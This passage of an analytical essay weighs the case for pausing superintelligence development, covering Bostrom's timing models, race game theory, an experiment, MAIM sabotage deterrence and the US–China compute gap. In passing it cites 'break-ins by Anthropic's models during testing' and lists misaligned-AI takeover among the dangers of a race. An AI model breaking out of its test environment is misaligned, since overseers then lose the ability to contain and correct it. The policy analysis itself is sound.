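This is a good objection to a pause after which the laboratory carries on as before, but much weaker against Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. If superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, each year without it gives billions of people another year of life, even if research makes no progress.

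### The lives lost to delay

A halt would also delay the benefits of AI, and some people would die waiting for them. Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* first made PauseAI's founder worry about AI, now makes this argument against long delays. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure all diseases and reverse ageing. He therefore likens building superintelligence to risky surgery on a patient who will otherwise die, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette.

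In his simplest model, people have an average of 40 years left to live without superintelligence. If it succeeds, everyone's yearly risk of death falls to that of a healthy 20-year-old today, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it raises life expectancy when:

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

That is true for any x below 97%. This limit depends heavily on how many years of life people would gain. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

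Bostrom counts only people alive today and says he has left future generations for later work. His 2003 research showed that if future generations also count, even very long delays can be worthwhile when they make extinction less likely. Someone who objects to extinction mainly because it would prevent all future lives has no reason to accept the 97% figure.

The average also doesn't show who lives and who dies. The same arithmetic would justify killing 97 of every 100 people so that the other three could live for 1,400 years, which hardly anyone would accept. Olle Häggström objects that a surgical patient consents to the operation, whereas AI companies have not asked the public. Bostrom recognises that the old and the sick have more to gain from an early launch, while the young and healthy have more time to wait for better odds.

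Waiting would do less harm if doctors could extend life without superintelligence, perhaps with the help of less powerful AI. Bostrom accepts that this could change his answer. If people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90% within five years, he says, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence.

### From near certainty to one chance in ten

Bostrom's next model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Another year is worthwhile if the research saves more lives than are lost during the delay. In the model, 2.5% of people die during each year of waiting. If the risk is 50% and research cuts it by a tenth every year, waiting a year lowers it by 5 percentage points, so the wait is worth it. If the risk is 10%, the same research lowers it by only 1 point, which doesn't make up for the deaths.

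The table gives the best length of delay in this version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The last row applies the paper's method to a starting risk of 10%, which Bostrom does not list.

| Risk if launched now | No safety progress | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | never launch | 35.5 years | 15.9 years | 4.9 years |
| 80% | no delay | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years |
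| 50% | no delay | no delay | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| 20% | no delay | no delay | 8 months | 2.6 years |
| 10% | no delay | no delay | no delay | 1.6 years |

If the risk of catastrophe is 99%, the results support something close to the halt Yudkowsky and Soares want, unless safety research progresses quickly. At 50%, the case for waiting depends on whether that research is making progress. At 10%, no rate of progress justifies a delay of even two years.

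These figures assume that people value a year of life in the distant future as much as one now. If each year counts for 3% less than the year before, it is best never to launch when the risk is 50% and safety makes no progress. With a 10% risk, launching at once is still best unless research is fast. A more cautious version also assumes that people dislike gambling with the years they already have. Even then, if the risk starts at 50% or more and falls by a tenth each year, the best time to launch is when the chance of killing everyone is still about 21%.

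Bostrom prefers nearly the opposite of halting now. He expects safety research to go fastest when researchers can study the finished system, so in many of his scenarios it is best to reach AGI quickly and then pause before using it widely. In one scenario, where AGI is five years away and today's risk is 20%, the best pause lasts about nine months. But this assumes that researchers can safely study a dangerous system before releasing it. Yudkowsky and Soares would dispute that, and the break-ins by Anthropic's models during testing give them some support. The plan also requires the developer to keep waiting while its rivals catch up.

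A lower estimate of the risk also weakens the claim that nobody can win the race. If superintelligence has a 90% chance of going well, some methods of building it must work, and a careful builder might be better at using them. That makes the duty-to-build argument much harder to dismiss. Someone who puts the risk at 10% can still support a halt on moral grounds, either for the sake of future generations or because no company has the right to take that chance with everyone's lives. Neither reason requires alignment to be hopeless.

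### How a halt could go wrong

Bostrom fears that a brief moratorium could turn into a permanent ban. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks this is unlikely. She compares those who worry about it to a man on fire who doesn't want her to put out the flames because he might never be warm again. If AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, she argues, people in the future will not forget about it.

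One of her own examples from 2022 suggests that she may be too relaxed about long delays. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the infection was killing 500,000 people worldwide every year. The ban did end, so it is better evidence for the danger of a very long halt than of a permanent one.

In the same November post, Grace disagrees with fellow safety advocates, who worry about over-regulation and about choosing exactly the right rules. She thinks the harm from stopping AI too much is "minuscule" compared with the harm from stopping it too little, and that a badly designed rule would usually slow AI down by accident.

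She is right if catastrophe is likely or if future generations count fully. But if the risk is 10% and only people alive today count, Bostrom's assumptions favor launching at once. Those people would gain an average of 1,260 more years of life, compared with only about 680 if the launch were delayed by 30 years, even if the delay removed the danger completely. Bad rules could also do harm beyond slowing AI down. Bostrom warns that a national security exemption could push AI work into the military, where there would be less public oversight.

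Grace is also less afraid than her colleagues of involving the public, which she says some of them treat as a "wild and crazy god". Bostrom worries that agitation for a pause could polarise opinion and lead a few people to violence.

A halt might also end with a sudden jump in AI's abilities. If companies stopped training larger models while chips and algorithms kept improving, the first developers to resume could advance very quickly, and society would have had no chance to adapt to the systems in between. People in the field call this build-up of unused potential an overhang.

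The size of the jump would depend on what the halt covers. In *yams's shortform*, the forum commenter yams argues that nobody can judge this objection confidently without a concrete proposal. AI companies' demand for computing power has increased chip production and led to attempts to build and restart nuclear power plants, so a halt that reduced this demand would probably slow hardware progress too. Yudkowsky and Soares would go further and ban research into better algorithms, along with the computing infrastructure for advanced AI. Less progress would then accumulate during the halt, but governments would have to police much more, and Bostrom fears that the enforcement apparatus could push the world towards totalitarianism. A pause on training alone, like the one in the 2023 letter, would be less intrusive but could allow a larger jump.

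Too few countries might agree to either kind. In the discussion of *AI pause will likely backfire*, its author predicts that governments will either pause without enough partners or give up on pausing. In the first case, their own work would stop while their rivals carried on, which PauseAI, Yudkowsky and Krueger all want to avoid.

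## When stopping alone makes sense: the game theory of a race

A country or company that stops building AI while a rival continues gives up its chance of winning, but it may make a catastrophe less likely. Whether stopping makes sense depends on how bad losing would be and how much danger a second competitor adds. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others do, is one way to compare these two factors.

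People who think stopping alone is foolish often treat the race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. The 2026 blog post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* disputes this and lets readers enter their own estimates of the risk. Small changes to these estimates can produce quite different games.

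### A model with two builders

Suppose two rivals must each decide whether to race or stop. Catastrophe is worth 0 to both and winning safely is worth 1. L is the value of losing to a rival who builds superintelligence safely, and M is the value of a joint halt. The risk of catastrophe is p if both race and q if only one builds. When both race, each is equally likely to win. One side's payoffs are then:

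- Both race: (1 − p) × (1 + L) ÷ 2
- It stops while the rival races: (1 − q) × L
- It races while the rival stops: 1 − q
- Both stop: M

The table sets M at 0.6 and tries three combinations of the other numbers.

| | L = 0.2, p = 50%, q = 20% | L = 0.2, p = 60%, q = 50% | L = 0.5, p = 50%, q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both race | 0.3 | 0.24 | 0.375 |
| Stop while the rival races | 0.16 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
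| Race while the rival stops | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Both stop | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Type of game | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Chicken |

With the first set of numbers, racing is better for each side than stopping, whether its rival stops (0.8 versus 0.6) or races (0.3 versus 0.16). Both sides therefore race, and each gets 0.3, half of what it would have got if both had stopped.

In the second case, building alone is so dangerous that neither side wants to do it if the other has stopped. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all keep to the plan. A halt can last without punishment for breaking it, but each side has to trust the other. Stopping is the better choice for a side only if it thinks its rival is more than 58% likely to stop.

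The third case is the same as the first, except that losing is less terrible. Stopping alone is now the better response to a rival that races, by 0.4 to 0.375. This is the game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to give way. It gives the halt camp only limited support, because a side that expects its rival to stop still prefers to race. A side should stop only if it is at least 89% sure that its rival will keep racing.

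Two conditions cover most of the possibilities. A joint halt holds without enforcement if q is greater than 1 − M, which means above 40% when M is 0.6. Stopping alone is the better reply to a racer if:

L > (1 − p) ÷ (1 + p − 2q)

If p is 50% and q is 20%, L has to be above about 0.45. If L is only 0.2, p would have to exceed 73%.

### Where the camps put different numbers

Amodei's warning that authoritarian states must not build AI first implies a low value of L. The first column describes the position of someone who shares his fear and thinks a careful developer working alone would probably succeed. That person can strongly favor a joint slowdown and still think slowing down alone is a mistake.

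Yudkowsky and Soares put both p and q close to 100%. Suppose each is 95% and L is 0.2. If the rival races, racing is worth 0.03 and stopping alone is worth 0.01, a small difference compared with the 0.6 from a joint halt. A side with these beliefs should stop if there is even a 4% chance that its rival will too. This fits Yudkowsky's call for a joint halt.

Stopping alone therefore makes the most sense for people with more moderate views. They think that one builder could probably manage the technology, that two racing each other probably couldn't, and that they could live with the other side winning.

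The value of M is just as disputed. Bostrom's simplest model, which compares 40 years of life with 1,400, would put a permanent halt at roughly 0.03. Even a joint race is worth more than that in all three columns, so there would be no dilemma. A halt of a few years, followed by a safer attempt, would be worth far more, so some of the disagreement about M is about how long a halt would last.

The model also gives both sides the same q, but careful builders don't believe their rivals are equally careful. In the third column, a side should go back to racing if it puts its rival's risk at just over 25% instead of 20%. Few people could defend an estimate of that risk to within five percentage points.

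L can also differ between a company and the public. Katja Grace wrote in TIME in 2023 that for most people it may not matter much if Meta beats Microsoft, though researchers and investors who want fame and fortune might care a great deal. So a company can face a prisoner's dilemma even when the public would be better off if the company dropped out. A low value of L is much easier to defend when the rival is a hostile government.

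Grace compares AI to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get across by stepping carefully, but one person considers sprinting because he trusts himself to sprint more carefully than someone else would. She also points out that the people can talk, make commitments and watch whether others keep them. The two-builder model excludes these options because each side chooses once without knowing what the other will do.

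### Choosing how careful to be

Developers also decide how many precautions to take. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each of n teams has a random capability, c, between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI succeeds with probability equal to the winning team's s and otherwise causes a disaster.

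A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The payoff 1 − e corresponds to L above. When μ is large, skill matters much more than speed gained by cutting corners.

The teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none of them can do better by changing only its own safety level. Suppose first that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. A team that cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε ÷ μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e to it. But it would have won anyway in one case out of n, and in those cases the cut adds ε to the risk of disaster. The gain equals the cost when:

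s = μ ÷ (e × n)

If the calculated safety level, s, is 1 or more, every team takes full precautions. Adding teams lowers s because each team then has a smaller chance of winning and so less to lose from carelessness. Greater enmity between teams also lowers s because losing is worse for them.

A team that knows its own capability, x, but not the other teams' chooses a safety level of x ÷ (en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team still wins, and it takes a bigger risk the less capable it is.

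If everyone's capabilities are public, the leader needs to consider only the runner-up. A leader who is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ ÷ e, again capped at 1. With a gap of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, that level is 0.6. To overtake, the runner-up would have to cut its own safety to 0.3, making its expected payoff from winning 0.3. Letting the leader win is worth 0.6 × 0.5, which is also 0.3, so the runner-up has no reason to try to overtake. A bigger gap would let the leader be safer, which is the argument careful builders make for having a lead.

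Averaging over all the possible capabilities gives the overall risk of disaster:

| What each team knows | Risk when μ is low | Risk when μ is higher |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ ÷ (en), if μ < en | 0 |
| Its own | 1 − nμ ÷ [(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], if μ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ ÷ [(n + 1)μⁿ] |
| Everyone's | 1 − μ ÷ [e(n + 1)], if μ < e | 1 − μ ÷ [e(n + 1)] + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹ ÷ [e(n + 1)μⁿ] |

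A few worked values show how strongly each factor can act.

| Teams (n) | Enmity (e) | Importance of skill (μ) | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity never makes the teams safer, and they are always safest when none knows any team's capability, including its own. The other effects have exceptions. If each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, adding teams can reduce the danger, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With enmity (e) at 0.5 and the importance of skill (μ) at 5, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five. When both enmity and the importance of skill are low, teams can be safer knowing everyone's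 capability than knowing only their own. With two teams, e at 0.2 and μ at 0.5, the risk is 35% if they know each other's capability and 72% if they know only their own.

The result about information concerns knowledge of rivals' capabilities, so it gives no reason to think that letting rivals inspect each other's precautions would be dangerous. Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy can get in the way of the trust an agreement needs. They recommend reducing enmity through joint projects and shared aims, and encouraging teams to merge.

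The halt camp would object to a more basic assumption, that any team can be completely safe if it goes slower. If the highest achievable s were 0.1, the risk could not fall below 90%, however friendly the teams were. The model also doesn't let teams choose not to build at all.

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of competitors using a different model, in which firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same total among more firms moves resources towards speed and raises the chance that AGI leads to doom. Above a critical number, firms keep racing even though the expected value of achieving AGI is negative.

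This is a problem for anyone who wants to found another careful company, but some new entrants could still help. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public developer can improve matters under some conditions, as can mergers, limits on resources and binding commitments by firms.

### An experiment with a small race

Equilibrium models assume that players calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) reports what people did in a race for small sums of money. The researchers recruited 471 people online and analysed the decisions of 338, in 172 pairs.

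Each player represented a technology company. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them 1.5 steps. If both chose Safe, each earned 1 unit, and if both chose Unsafe, each earned 2. If they chose differently, the unsafe player earned 2.4 and the safe one 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player who went furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

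Only the winner then risked a setback, which would wipe out all their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

In a race of nine rounds, the average length under these rules, two players who always chose Safe would get 59 units each. Two who always chose Unsafe could expect about 61 units each if the maximum risk was 10%, but only 27 if it was 60% and 7 if it was 90%. Players in the two riskier groups therefore had a lot to gain if both chose Safe. But a player facing someone who always chose Safe could win the whole prize by choosing Unsafe just once, which carried a setback risk of only 10% even in the riskiest group.

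Players chose Unsafe 56% of the time whether the maximum risk was 60% or 90%, although the researchers had predicted safer play at 90%. The difference between the two groups was only 0.03 standard deviations. The prediction that people's general appetite for risk would affect their choices also failed. In the 10% group, which the researchers added later, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time, about a third of a standard deviation more than in the other groups.

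The better-known findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The strongest is that players tended to copy their rivals. In the most detailed analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just done so. This estimate is less secure than it looks, because the form of analysis the researchers had planned gave a ratio of about 1.3, which narrowly missed statistical significance.

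The evidence for the paper's title is weaker. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third. This result was barely significant in one version of the analysis (p = 0.048) and not significant in another (p = 0.113). But among players who had chosen Unsafe, those who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that combined all these situations found no tendency for players who were behind to take more risks.

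A laboratory game can show that people sometimes take risks that leave both sides worse off, and can suggest how that behaviour spreads from one player to another. This one can't show that competition causes unsafe choices, because every participant had a rival, so there was no comparison group. A setback also hurt only the winner, whereas an AI catastrophe would hurt the loser and everyone else too. That might make real developers more cautious than the players, or less cautious if they ignore harm to others. How people play for £2 also tells us little about how a government would act if it feared for its survival.

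Developers who copy their rivals can spread restraint as well as risk. Fernández Domingos and Han modelled four simple strategies. When the maximum risk was 90%, the only equilibrium was to start by playing Safe and then copy the rival's last move. At 10% and 60%, starting with Unsafe was better. A developer who acts cautiously first may therefore find others following, but mainly if they also believe the danger is great.

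### The academic case against racing

*Against racing to AGI*, by the philosophers Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum, argues that racing is a mistake even for a country that cares only about itself. It starts with a prisoner's dilemma and changes the payoffs in three steps to turn it into a stag hunt. Only the ranking of the payoffs is meant to matter.

| Stage of the argument | Both stop | Race while the rival stops | Both race | Stop while the rival races |
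|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| A race adds many dangers | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| The winner may not dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Cooperation and deterrence bring benefits | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

The first change reflects several largely independent dangers, including a takeover by misaligned AI, the winner's misuse of its power, a preventive war and a gradual transfer of control from people to machines. Better alignment techniques would directly address only the first. Much of the rest would require political agreements and new laws, which take time.

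Racing also makes safety research less useful. Tests that reveal a dangerous system do little good if competition forces the developer to release it anyway. If AI advances twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation before the next one replaces it.

The second change follows from doubts about whether being one step ahead would let a country dominate the others. It might need to be many steps ahead, and rivals could prevent that by stealing its models, training their own on its outputs, or attacking its data centres.

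This is a good objection to the hope of total victory, but *Against racing to AGI* applies it only to the payoff for winning. If winning doesn't bring domination, losing should be less terrible too, yet the paper keeps the payoff for stopping alone at 0 throughout. Raising that payoff above 1 would make stopping the better response to a rival that races, as in the game of chicken. A supporter of racing could answer that a country that stopped altogether would fall many steps behind, and its rival might then dominate it. On this view, slowing down a little would be much safer than stopping.

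The last change turns a tie into a clear preference for mutual restraint. It is also the change sceptics would resist most, because it assumes that rivals can cooperate well enough to collect the benefits. If each side suspects the other of cheating, neither can choose "both stop", so a good deal depends on verification.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race regardless. They think such certainty is unrealistic, because a country's behaviour affects what its rival does. A country that races gives its rival a reason to race too, and may convince it that restraint is impossible. In a stag hunt, this alone could ruin a halt that both sides would otherwise have kept.

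They cite three signs that governments were not yet racing in 2025: states had invested fairly little in frontier AI, researchers still moved between countries, and developers gave away many of their best models. These signs don't show that companies weren't racing.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, which the same two philosophers wrote with Matthew Rendall in October 2026, also considers how a race could affect relations between nuclear powers. A country that starts a race could lose it, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. Governments can count a rival's missiles but cannot reliably measure its AI. Two governments might therefore both expect to win a war, or one might strike because it fears it is about to fall behind. Although teams in Armstrong and colleagues' model were safest when they knew nothing about anyone's capabilities, the same ignorance could be disastrous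 between nuclear powers in a crisis.

In the two-builder model, the danger of a preventive attack raises q as well as p, since a country building alone might provoke one. That makes a joint halt more stable. But the paper gives reasons to doubt that an attack is likely at present. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and a country seems unlikely to risk nuclear war over activity that looks harmless. An attack would become more likely if a rival's AI were visibly improving itself very rapidly.

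The paper also responds to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who argued in 2024 that the United States should race in order to be safe. He wrote that with a healthy lead, the country could "cash in" part of it by spending extra time on alignment, and then set up an international safety regime from a position of strength. He doubted that such a regime could be achieved earlier, and *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* quotes him as calling hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful".

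His plan requires China to wait while America builds a technology that could overwhelm it. It also requires the American government to use its lead to work on safety, and *Triple Risk* finds little sign that the Trump administration would, though a different government might. An American monopoly might also help a dictator take power in America. These are serious problems for a national race, but they don't settle whether one safety-minded company should stop while others in the same country continue.

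### Threatening to sabotage the leader

If China would not wait, its threat to disable American AI projects could discourage America from racing, and an American threat could do the same to China. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A country close to building superintelligence threatens its rivals whether it keeps control of the AI or loses it. Its rivals would therefore disable the project before it succeeded, and a government that expected this would not attempt one.

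Rivals could begin with espionage and then secretly corrupt a training run so that the finished AI performed badly. If that failed, they could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, and as a last resort they could bomb it. Hendrycks and colleagues think such attacks are easy enough that deterrence already exists by default. Data centres above ground have no defence against hypersonic missiles, and building one deep underground could take three to five times as long as usual, which would give rivals more time to interfere.

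The threat of sabotage changes the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma in the first column of the two-builder model. Suppose a side that stops will try to sabotage a rival that doesn't, and succeeds 60% of the time. If it succeeds, both sides are halted, which is worth 0.6 to the saboteur but only 0.4 to the victim, because the victim has wasted its investment. Racing against a side that has stopped now yields 0.56 on average, down from 0.8 and less than the 0.6 from stopping too. Stopping while the other side races yields 0.42, up from 0.16 and more than the 0.3 from racing too. Each side now does better by stopping, whatever the other does.

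The effect disappears if sabotage is unreliable or too dangerous. If it worked less than half the time, a side would again be tempted to race when its rival had stopped. If each attempt carried more than about a 29% chance of a war that destroyed both countries, a side facing a racing rival would do better to race too than to stop and sabotage its rival.

Hendrycks and colleagues prefer deterrence to a voluntary moratorium. They argue that militaries want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger a pause, and that each side would suspect the other of secret work. They also oppose an American crash programme to build superintelligence first, because it would invite attack. They present MAIM as a way to stabilise the situation without lengthy treaty negotiations.

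Their instructions for keeping it stable still resemble arms control. Governments would agree not to fortify their data centres, make clear which actions would provoke which responses, and allow inspections so that nobody attacked a harmless commercial service. They would also put large data centres far from cities. Rivals who could arrange all this might also be able to agree to limit AI, although the threat of sabotage would give them a stronger reason to comply.

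*Against racing to AGI* takes deterrence seriously as a way to gain time but raises several objections. Deterrence works only if each government believes that the others think superintelligence is extremely dangerous or decisive, and would attack to prevent it. A leader who failed to understand this could blunder into a conflict. Companies might also improve their security, perhaps with AI's help, until hackers and spies could no longer do enough damage. That would leave only missiles, and a government might strike the wrong data centre because it had misjudged what was inside. *Triple Risk* doubts that cyberattacks would be enough and that nuclear powers would readily bomb each other's data centres.

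Even successful sabotage might only delay superintelligence, because researchers would keep finding more efficient methods and developers could eventually train dangerous systems without data centres large enough for an enemy to find. Deterrence might also encourage governments to build AI that is good at defeating rivals and seeking power, which could make it harder to align.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cannot say whether deterrence carries a greater risk of nuclear war than a race would. Deterrence by a foreign government would also do little about competition at home, because American companies would still have the same reasons to race each other below whatever level of capability would provoke an attack.

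## China and the value of a lead

American politicians usually answer calls to slow AI down by pointing to China. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Altman and Musk echoed him, House Speaker Mike Johnson said that America could not have a moratorium without losing its competitive edge to China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wanted to hold the companies accountable for what they create, but also said it was important to stay ahead. Qi (2026) reported both remarks in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. President Trump repeated on Truth Social that whoever wins AI wins, and Leavy (2026) applauded him in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

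Amodei wants companies to keep training models, only more slowly, so Johnson was rejecting something Amodei had not proposed. But Amodei takes the worry seriously, and told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" in his plan was what to do if China and other adversaries chose not to slow down. The worry is justified if China is close enough to overtake the United States, is trying to, and would do great harm with the lead.

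### How far behind China is

Estimates of the gap between the best American and Chinese models range from two months to a year. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which it said outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The same week, an unnamed Anthropic executive put the company's lead over Chinese competitors at six to twelve months. Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-founded the model-ranking site Arena, said people used to put Chinese open models six to nine months behind, but that the gap might now be only two or three months. The Chinese news site 观察者网 (2026) reported both estimates in *“中国AI只差两三个月”，硅谷坐不住了* ("China's AI is only two or three months behind, and Silicon Valley can't sit still").

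Some of these sources have an interest in the answer. Anthropic gains from telling customers that it is far ahead and from telling Washington that its lead is in danger. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported that same month that the company was urging tighter export controls because Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and alter, four months behind frontier US models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

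Chinese state media prefer to give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3%, the lowest on record, and Qi cites a figure of 2.7% from Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. Nobody can convert these figures into months. If a test is easy enough for all the leading models to do well, their scores will be close even if one model is much better at harder work.

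The gap may now be growing again. In November 2026 the US government and American AI companies moved to block the smuggled chips, chips rented abroad, and American model outputs that Chinese developers relied on. Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, describes the American lead growing from between three and six months to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, also gives nine months as the upper end. Both wrote within weeks of the new measures, so these figures are forecasts.

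### The gap in chips

America's lead in compute, meaning the chips and computing time used to train and run AI, is much larger. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, a study for the research group Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) examined one of China's largest AI data centres, in Inner Mongolia. They counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could use, and used sales figures to work out which chips were probably inside. They concluded that Horinger has as much computing capacity as 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

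Cottier and Bye's estimate is rough, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100s, or about 3% to 12% of Colossus 2. But they searched China's main data-centre hubs and found only two other sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028, still far below what Colossus 2 has today.

The national gap is somewhat smaller. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts America's compute advantage at about nine to one. The research firm Rhodium Group counts all the compute available to Chinese firms and projects a ratio of six or seven to one for 2027 under present policies.

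China's main shortage so far has been chips, not buildings or electricity. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) count over 24 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in China and 56 in the United States, although this includes data centres that do no AI work. Yew and Wen (2026), in *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage*, single out electricity as China's strength. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner expected power, rather than chips, to limit the largest training sites, which would have favoured China.

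That shortage will be hard to fix. Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much computing power as Nvidia, according to *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026). AI chips also need a special kind of fast memory, which China struggles to make. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

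China's government is spending heavily to catch up. Hart (2026), in *AI Hardware Split as China Targets 9,800 Exaflops by 2030*, reports planned investment of $532 billion over five years.

### How export controls change the gap

American chips have been reaching China despite the controls. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion worth through Malaysia. A commentary, *The China syndrome threatens America’s AI lead even with chip controls* (2026), says Chinese companies and the Chinese military have $10 billion worth of Nvidia's restricted chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has testified that the company broke no trade laws.

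Chinese developers could also legally rent American chips in data centres outside China until the Commerce Department closed the loophole in November. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) estimates how much difference such rules could make by 2030. In one scenario, President Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese firms rent computing power from American cloud companies. In the other, the government enforces strict controls on renting, smuggling and chip sales. The table shows how many times more computing power the United States would have than Chinese firms in each scenario.

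| US policy | China's chip production grows slowly | China's chip production grows quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Deal on renting | 5 times | 3 times |
| Strict enforcement | 17 times | 5 times |

America stays ahead in all four cases. Strict controls make the most difference if China's own chip industry disappoints. Huang and others argue that controls spur China to build that industry faster. If they are right, strict enforcement makes the right-hand column more likely. Rhodium expects a muddled policy somewhere between the two scenarios.

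Direct chip sales could matter even more. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give it more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029.

### The dispute over distillation

China's models are surprisingly good if it has so much less compute. American officials and companies attribute this partly to distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. A joint report that the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) helped to write says that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and that American firms are helping to supply the training data.

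Copying could be the main cause of China's AI progress or only one of several, and it is hard to establish which. American companies have a commercial reason to blame copying, and Chinese ones have a reason to play it down.

A developer can use distillation to catch up with a rival but not to get far ahead, because the rival's model is the source of the improvement. If Chinese progress depends mostly on copying, a slowdown in America would soon slow China too. If it comes mostly from China's own research, Chinese developers could carry on, although with far fewer chips. American officials who stress distillation therefore weaken the case that China would race ahead if America slowed down, though they strengthen the case for guarding American models.

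### Whether Beijing is racing

In Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, Scott Alexander describes China's strategy as "fast follow". He writes that Chinese planners expect to need about ten years to catch up in chip production. Until then, they accept models one or two years behind America's and try to win by using AI in factories, robots, drones and public services. He says they don't really believe in superintelligence, with a few exceptions such as the head of the AI company DeepSeek.

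His account comes mostly from conversations with other people who follow the subject, and Chinese models have since come closer than he expected. But China's behaviour towards American chips supports it. Hart reports that Chinese buyers avoid them even where Washington has licensed the sale, and Rhodium thinks Beijing is giving up chips now to become self-reliant. A government that expected superintelligence to arrive within two or three years and determine who ruled the world would probably buy every chip it could get.

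The House report attributes more ambition to China, describing the free release of Chinese models as a deliberate, state-funded strategy to make other countries dependent on them. In that case China is competing for customers and influence, which a country can win without building superintelligence first.

Beijing reacted badly to the American debate about slowing down. Amodei's September essay also asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and chip-making equipment. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports the commerce ministry's hostile reply. Qi's article in Global Times quotes Chinese experts who see the slowdown camp and its opponents in Washington as partners in containing China. One of them, telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, said of the American companies, "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

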